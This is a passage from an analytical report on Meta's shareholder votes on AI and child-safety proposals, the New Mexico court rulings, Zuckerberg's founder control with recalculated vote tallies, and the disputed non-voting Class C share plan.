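Judge Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance. On August 6, 2026 he ruled that it had and ordered the company to pay another $567 million. Of this, $420 million will fund treatment for young people, according to Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). He also ordered a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, mandatory warnings and restrictions on AI chatbots. These measures cover only New Mexico, and PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* notes that Meta has no deadline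 for introducing them. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said it would appeal. It told Fox Business that it works hard to keep people safe and has been open about the difficulties.

The judge accepted parts of Meta's defense. He found that its platforms are valuable to many people, that other companies share responsibility for the harm, and that criminals use Snapchat more than any other platform for sextortion. Generative AI was a small part of the case. Most of the evidence concerned recommendation algorithms and features such as endless scrolling, and his findings on chatbots and sexualized conversations take up one short paragraph.

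The verdict supports the filers' view that Meta's public statements were a poor guide to the risks, and that this could become expensive. But Proxy Impact's 2024 proposal asked for a report within a year, so Meta could have published it as late as 2025. By then the state's lawsuit was more than a year old, and the conduct it challenged was older still. The report could have warned shareholders about the size of the problem, but it could not have prevented the lawsuit.

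### The arguments the board could have made

The board's main argument was duplication, which was strongest where filers asked what steps Meta was taking. Against the 2026 proposal on executive pay, the board also argued that its compensation committee is best placed to design bonuses. This does not answer the request, because Proxy Impact had asked that same committee to study the idea and publish its conclusions, and had left the decision to it.

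Misinformation is hard to measure because someone has to decide what is false before anyone can count it, and reasonable people will dispute many of those decisions. Meta had raised this difficulty with the Oversight Board, but Meta's directors did not use it to oppose Arjuna's proposal. It would have been a better argument than their claim that existing disclosures were enough, because it explains why a figure was missing. The argument has become stronger in the United States since Meta stopped paying outside experts to decide what is false.

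Legal exposure is probably the best argument the board left out. Opposing lawyers could quote a report that lists the dangers of Meta's products and admits which safeguards fail. The misinformation and data proposals allowed Meta to omit legally privileged information, but privilege mainly protects confidential communications with lawyers and does not cover every embarrassing fact. In 2026 the board said it considers the cost, feasibility and risks of carrying out any shareholder proposal, but it never explained what those costs or risks would be in its responses on AI and child safety.

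The concern is understandable given the sums at stake. Proxy Impact warned in May 2026 of a possible European fine of up to $12 billion. In October, another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate case about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that the judge based the penalty on 26 deceptive statements over more than 11 years, and found that Facebook continued to make promises after its employees warned that it could not keep them. Meta had argued that the state never showed that any New Mexican saw, relied on or was harmed by the statements. The state's attorney general expects Meta to appeal.

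However, Meta was punished in both New Mexico cases for reassuring the public, not for admitting to problems. Saying nothing about its failures would protect Meta from some lawsuits, but the board was telling shareholders in writing that Meta's safeguards and disclosures were already good enough.

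## What the votes show about founder control

In 2024, outside shareholders rejected the board's advice on two proposals, on AI misinformation and child safety, which would both have won majorities without the Class B votes. Both would still have lost if every share had carried one vote, so founder control made the official results look much worse but did not cause the defeats. Later proposals on AI and child safety drew less support.

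### Three ways to count the votes

A one-share-one-vote count estimates what would have happened if Zuckerberg had kept his stake but lost his extra votes. It supplements the official result and the outside vote, which leaves out the Class B shares.

The table applies all three counts to the vote totals Meta reported for 2024, 2025 and 2026. It also includes two proposals about voting itself. One asked Meta to give every share one vote, and the other asked it to publish results by share class.

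| Proposal | Year | Official result | Outside vote | One-share-one-vote count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI misinformation | 2024 | 16.7% | 53.6% | 43.9% |
| Child safety | 2024 | 18.5% | 59.1% | 48.4% |
| AI-targeted advertising | 2024 | 14.5% | 46.3% | 37.9% |
| AI data | 2025 | 9.9% | 31.9% | 26.1% |
| Child safety | 2025 | 13.4% | 43.0% | 35.3% |
| Deepfakes | 2025 | 6.5% | 20.7% | 17.0% |
| AI data | 2026 | 10.2% | 33.0% | 26.9% |
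| Chatbot data | 2026 | 6.6% | 21.4% | 17.5% |
| Child safety in executive pay | 2026 | 3.4% | 11.1% | 9.1% |
| Equal voting rights | 2024 | 26.3% | 83.9% | 68.8% |
| Equal voting rights | 2025 | 25.8% | 82.5% | 67.6% |
| Equal voting rights | 2026 | 26.5% | 85.4% | 69.8% |
| Results by share class | 2024 | 17.1% | 54.7% | 44.9% |
| Results by share class | 2025 | 20.6% | 65.9% | 54.0% |
| Results by share class | 2026 | 20.1% | 64.9% | 53.1% |

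The misinformation proposal received 838.8 million votes for and 4,175.4 million against, a total of 5,014.2 million. The official result is:

838.8 ÷ 5,014.2 = 16.7%

The Class B shares at the meeting carried 3,448.1 million votes. Meta's filing calls this a number of shares, but it must be votes, because Meta had only about 345 million Class B shares. If all of those votes went against the proposal, the outside vote is:

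838.8 ÷ (5,014.2 − 3,448.1) = 838.8 ÷ 1,566.1 = 53.6%

Counting the 344.8 million Class B shares at one vote each gives:

838.8 ÷ (1,566.1 + 344.8) = 838.8 ÷ 1,910.9 = 43.9%

Other estimates differ slightly. The Illinois State Treasurer's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026) puts outside support at 53.4%, assuming Zuckerberg followed the board's recommendation. Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) gives 56.3%, which simple subtraction does not reproduce. Open MIC also excluded a small group of corporate insiders, but to reach 56.3% it would have had to remove about 76 million more opposing votes, and it did not say whose they were. In all three estimates, the proposal won a narrow majority of the outside vote.

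### The activists' case and the board's reply

Open MIC argued that dual-class shares make managers less accountable to investors and encourage risky behavior. NorthStar Asset Management, which has filed the equal-voting proposal for 12 years in a row, doubts that Meta's directors can be independent. Its *Shareholder Rebuttal to Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Opposition Statement* (2026) argued that directors cannot act as a check on a founder whose support they need to keep their seats. NorthStar wanted the board to phase out the extra votes within seven years or on another timetable the board could justify.

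NorthStar blamed the share structure for many costs, including more than $80 billion of losses since 2020 at Reality Labs, Meta's virtual reality division, and a $190 million settlement in November 2025 of claims that directors had failed to oversee Meta's data practices. These are serious failures, but companies with ordinary share structures also make bad investments and break privacy laws. The votes on equal voting are better evidence of discontent. Each year, between 82% and 85% of the outside vote supported equal voting, and the proposal would have passed if every share had carried one vote. NorthStar put the 2025 figure at 88%, which is higher than Meta's totals support.

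The Illinois Treasurer, who invests in Meta on behalf of a college savings trust, made a much smaller proposal that would require Meta to publish how each class of shares voted, without changing Zuckerberg's voting power. He argued that ownership tables show who could decide a vote, but not how anyone voted. Duluth Trading Company and Salem Media Group already publish this breakdown, and Nike does so for director elections. The Treasurer said that Meta had not identified any significant burden in doing the same.

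The board opposed both changes. NorthStar quotes the board as saying that the share structure "allows management to focus on the long term" and that the directors provide "robust independent oversight". The board also said that it reviews the structure regularly and that equal voting was unnecessary. Meta has a lead independent director, and its directors meet without management. Meta (2026) said that a new set of committees, including one for risk and strategy, had made the board more effective and that the directors were overseeing the company's work on youth safety.

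Meta also presents its position to the firms that advise investors. Glass Lewis, one of these firms, says it met with Meta about a shareholder proposal on March 3, 2025, and held two meetings with filers on March 13.

Meta's returns give the long-term argument some support. Glass Lewis put them at 23.4% a year over the five years to the end of 2024, against 14.5% for the S&P 500. Outside shareholders also bought their shares knowing that Zuckerberg controlled the company. But Glass Lewis's peer group of large technology and media companies returned 22.9%, and many of those companies have no controlling founder, so the returns are weak evidence that investors need to give up their votes to do well.

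The claim of independent oversight is harder to defend, because Zuckerberg can decide who sits on the board. In 2024, about 59% of the outside vote withheld support from Peggy Alford, but she kept her seat. The following year, Glass Lewis advised investors to withhold votes from Alford, Marc Andreessen, Andrew Houston and Tony Xu because the board had not carried out a proposal that most unaffiliated shareholders had backed. All four were re-elected. Corpgov's *Meta AGM Results* reports that John Elkann won 44.6% of the outside vote in 2026 and had missed more than a quarter of his meetings.

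Founder control and plurality voting both protect Meta's directors. Under plurality voting, a nominee without an opponent can win with a single vote, so outside shareholders would need to nominate rival candidates to remove a director, even if Zuckerberg had no extra votes.

### Which results founder control changed

All nine proposals on AI and child safety would have failed even with one vote per share. The 2024 child safety proposal came closest, and would have passed if about 30 million of the 1.9 billion votes had switched sides. Two proposals won a majority of outside shareholders' votes, but Zuckerberg's stake of about 13% was enough to defeat them even without his extra votes.

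This is only an estimate, since shareholders might vote differently if a proposal had a real chance of passing. Some investors may support proposals at Meta as a protest without consequences, and would examine the details more closely if the board might have to act on them. Filers might also campaign harder. Even a majority vote would have been only advisory.

Founder control did change the results of other votes. In 2024, Meta's proposal to amend its employee stock plan passed with 72% of the official vote. If all the Class B votes supported it, only 11% of the outside vote did, and with one vote per share it would have failed with 27% support. A new stock plan passed in 2025 with about 21% of the outside vote. That year, about 93% of the outside vote also favored an annual vote on executive pay, but Meta kept it at once every three years, as the board had recommended.

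Zuckerberg's extra votes have mattered most on pay and on his own control, where outside shareholders largely agree with each other, though they were much more divided about AI.

The extra votes also affect which proposals can return. The child safety proposal won 13.4% in 2025, below the 15% that a subject needs after two votes, so Meta could have excluded it in 2026. That may be why Proxy Impact asked about executive pay instead. With one vote per share, child safety would have had 35.3% and the 2026 AI data proposal 26.9%, both above the highest threshold of 25%. The proposals would have failed anyway, but founder control made them much easier to keep off later ballots.

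### Support at other companies

Microsoft and Apple have no controlling founder, and similar proposals lost there too. Arjuna's Microsoft proposal received 21% of the vote, and a broader request about Apple's use of AI received 37.5% in 2024. Meta's misinformation proposal officially received a smaller share than either, but with one vote per share it would have received 43.9%, more than both.

Meta's shareholders may have been more supportive than Microsoft's and Apple's because Meta runs social networks, where misinformation spreads, while the other two mostly sell software and devices. They may also have felt free to protest because the proposal could not pass. Open MIC put the outside vote at Alphabet at 45.7%, but this does not show which explanation is right, because Alphabet owns YouTube and is also controlled by its founders.

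Directors of a company without a controlling shareholder have more reason to worry about a protest vote like the 21% at Microsoft, because the same investors could vote against them at the next election. At Meta, dissenting investors can embarrass the directors, but Zuckerberg can outvote them.

### Advisers and large investors

ISS supported the misinformation proposal in 2024. In 2025 Glass Lewis recommended votes for all three proposals on AI data, deepfakes and child safety. It said more disclosure on AI data would help shareholders understand how Meta manages the risks, and a report on deepfakes could help them judge Meta's regulatory and reputational risks. It also wanted assurance that Meta was managing the risks to child safety.

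None of the three proposals won a majority of the outside vote, so many investors must have disagreed with Glass Lewis. Some may have accepted the board's argument that existing disclosures were enough. Others may have wanted more information but disliked how a proposal was worded. NLPC's unclear reference to "external data", for example, gave investors a reason to vote no even if they were worried about privacy.

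A few large investors strongly influence the outside vote. Glass Lewis's ownership table shows that Vanguard, BlackRock, Fidelity's parent FMR, Capital Research and State Street together held about 27% of Meta's shares in May 2025. If they had voted all of those shares, they would have cast about 44% of the outside votes on the AI data proposal. To win an outside majority against all five, filers would need nearly nine-tenths of the remaining outside votes.

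This weakens the claim that Zuckerberg is the only obstacle. Even with equal voting rights, the filers would have had to persuade several of these firms, and the 2025 and 2026 results suggest they were far from doing so.

### What happened after the votes

The board's response to the voting proposals suggests that a majority of outside shareholders has little direct influence on it. The request for results by share class won 65.9% of the outside vote in 2025. The board opposed it again in 2026, and Meta again published only combined totals. Granting this request would not have taken any votes from Zuckerberg, so the board's refusal is stronger evidence of indifference to outside votes than its refusal to end his control.

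The effect on AI and child safety is harder to judge. After the misinformation proposal won its outside majority, Meta ended fact-checking in the US, which was not what Arjuna had wanted. Meta has kept adding protections for teenagers, but it faced lawsuits and regulators at the same time, so a new safety feature would not prove that the vote had worked.

Lawsuits have cost Meta more than shareholder proposals have. Libbey (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg doesn't believe in delegation. His shareholders don't get a vote* that Meta has agreed to pay up to $18.59 billion over ten years to resolve litigation about social media and teenagers' mental health, though some of the payments depend on future conditions. On November 17, a shareholder sued Zuckerberg and other executives and directors, alleging that they had failed to address risks to children. Shareholders who cannot win a vote can still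 ask a court to decide whether directors met their legal duties, but a court cannot order a report just because investors would find it useful.

### The plan for non-voting shares

The largest dispute over Zuckerberg's control is now in court. In October 2026, Meta announced a third class of stock, Class C, which carries no votes. Every shareholder would receive one Class C share for each Class A or Class B share they held. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) states that the company could use the new shares to raise money and pay employees.

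Outside shareholders had no vote on the plan. On October 20, seven companies through which Zuckerberg holds his shares approved it in writing. They held 56.1% of the voting power, enough to approve the plan without a meeting.

Meta says the new class would help it pay for AI infrastructure. But it could have raised about $700 billion by selling stock before Zuckerberg lost his voting majority, according to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026). Based on April 2026 share counts, Meta would have had to add about 1.2 billion Class A shares to the existing 2.2 billion before that happened. Meta may have good reasons to want non-voting stock, but it did not need it to raise very large sums while keeping Zuckerberg in control.

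Zuckerberg also had a personal reason to want the shares. California was considering a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, and he would have had to sell stock to pay it. Selling Class B shares would have reduced his voting power. Voters rejected the tax in November, but the plan remained in place.

The independent directors negotiated a smaller share issue but could not get Zuckerberg to agree to an eventual end to his special voting control. *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) reports that in August he asked for 20 Class C shares for every existing share, along with a pay package. A special committee of three directors called this "excessive", and the final plan gives one Class C share for each existing share. Libbey reports that the directors also sought terms that would eventually have ended his special voting control, and that he refused.

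On October 27, two pension and benefit funds of a steamfitters' union and two individual investors sued in the Delaware Court of Chancery. They accuse Zuckerberg of breaching his duties as controlling shareholder and all 12 directors of approving unfair terms. They allege that he "bullied" the committee by threatening to block new voting shares and to leave California. They call the second threat empty because the tax would have applied to anyone living in the state on January 1, 2026. They also argue that the committee's members, Robert Kimmitt, Charlie Songhurst and Tony Xu, were not independent of him. Meta responds that independent directors recommended the plan and the board approved it unanimously.

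Past lawsuits give the investors some hope. Facebook, as Meta was then called, proposed a similar class of shares in 2016. More than 70% of disinterested shares opposed it, Libbey notes, but Zuckerberg's votes carried it. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in September 2017. Axios' *Facebook folds on stock reclassification* (2017) reports that Zuckerberg had been due to testify the following Tuesday. More recently, according to Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*, the Delaware court blocked a restructuring meant to preserve the founders' control of the internet company Cloudflare, and the company is seeking a review. Google's founders, however, settled a similar case in 2013 and issued their non-voting shares the next year.

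Meta wanted a full trial before the plan took effect on January 19, 2027. Law360's *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing* reports that the court instead scheduled a hearing on whether to block the plan temporarily. Meta then promised in a court document not to issue Class C shares during the litigation, according to *Facebook-Konzern* (Knauth, 2026). *Meta setzt die Ausgabe der C-Aktien während der Klagen aus* (Dobler, 2026) notes that the revised company charter is still due to take effect on January 19. The court has combined ten lawsuits into one case and set a trial for April, according to *April Delaware Trial Will Decide Whether Meta Can Shield Zuckerberg's Voting Power* (Scott, 2026).

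If Meta wins, the new shares would not immediately change the result of any vote, because Zuckerberg would keep his majority and the ceiling on outside support would stay at 31%. The plan would mainly prevent his control from shrinking as he sells stock or Meta issues more of it. Libbey says Zuckerberg could sell up to 20% of his Class C shares. If all three classes had the same price, selling the full 20% would reduce his stake in the company from about 13.4% to 12.1%, but he would keep all his votes.

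Outside shareholders' maximum share of the vote could even fall if Meta paid employees in nonvoting Class C shares and used its cash to buy back Class A shares, because they would have fewer votes while Zuckerberg kept all of his. Small shareholders could also find it harder to qualify to submit proposals, because Rule 14a-8 counts only shares that can vote on the proposal. A $2,000 holding might become $1,000 of Class A and $1,000 of Class C, which would no longer meet the minimum for those who have held shares for three years.
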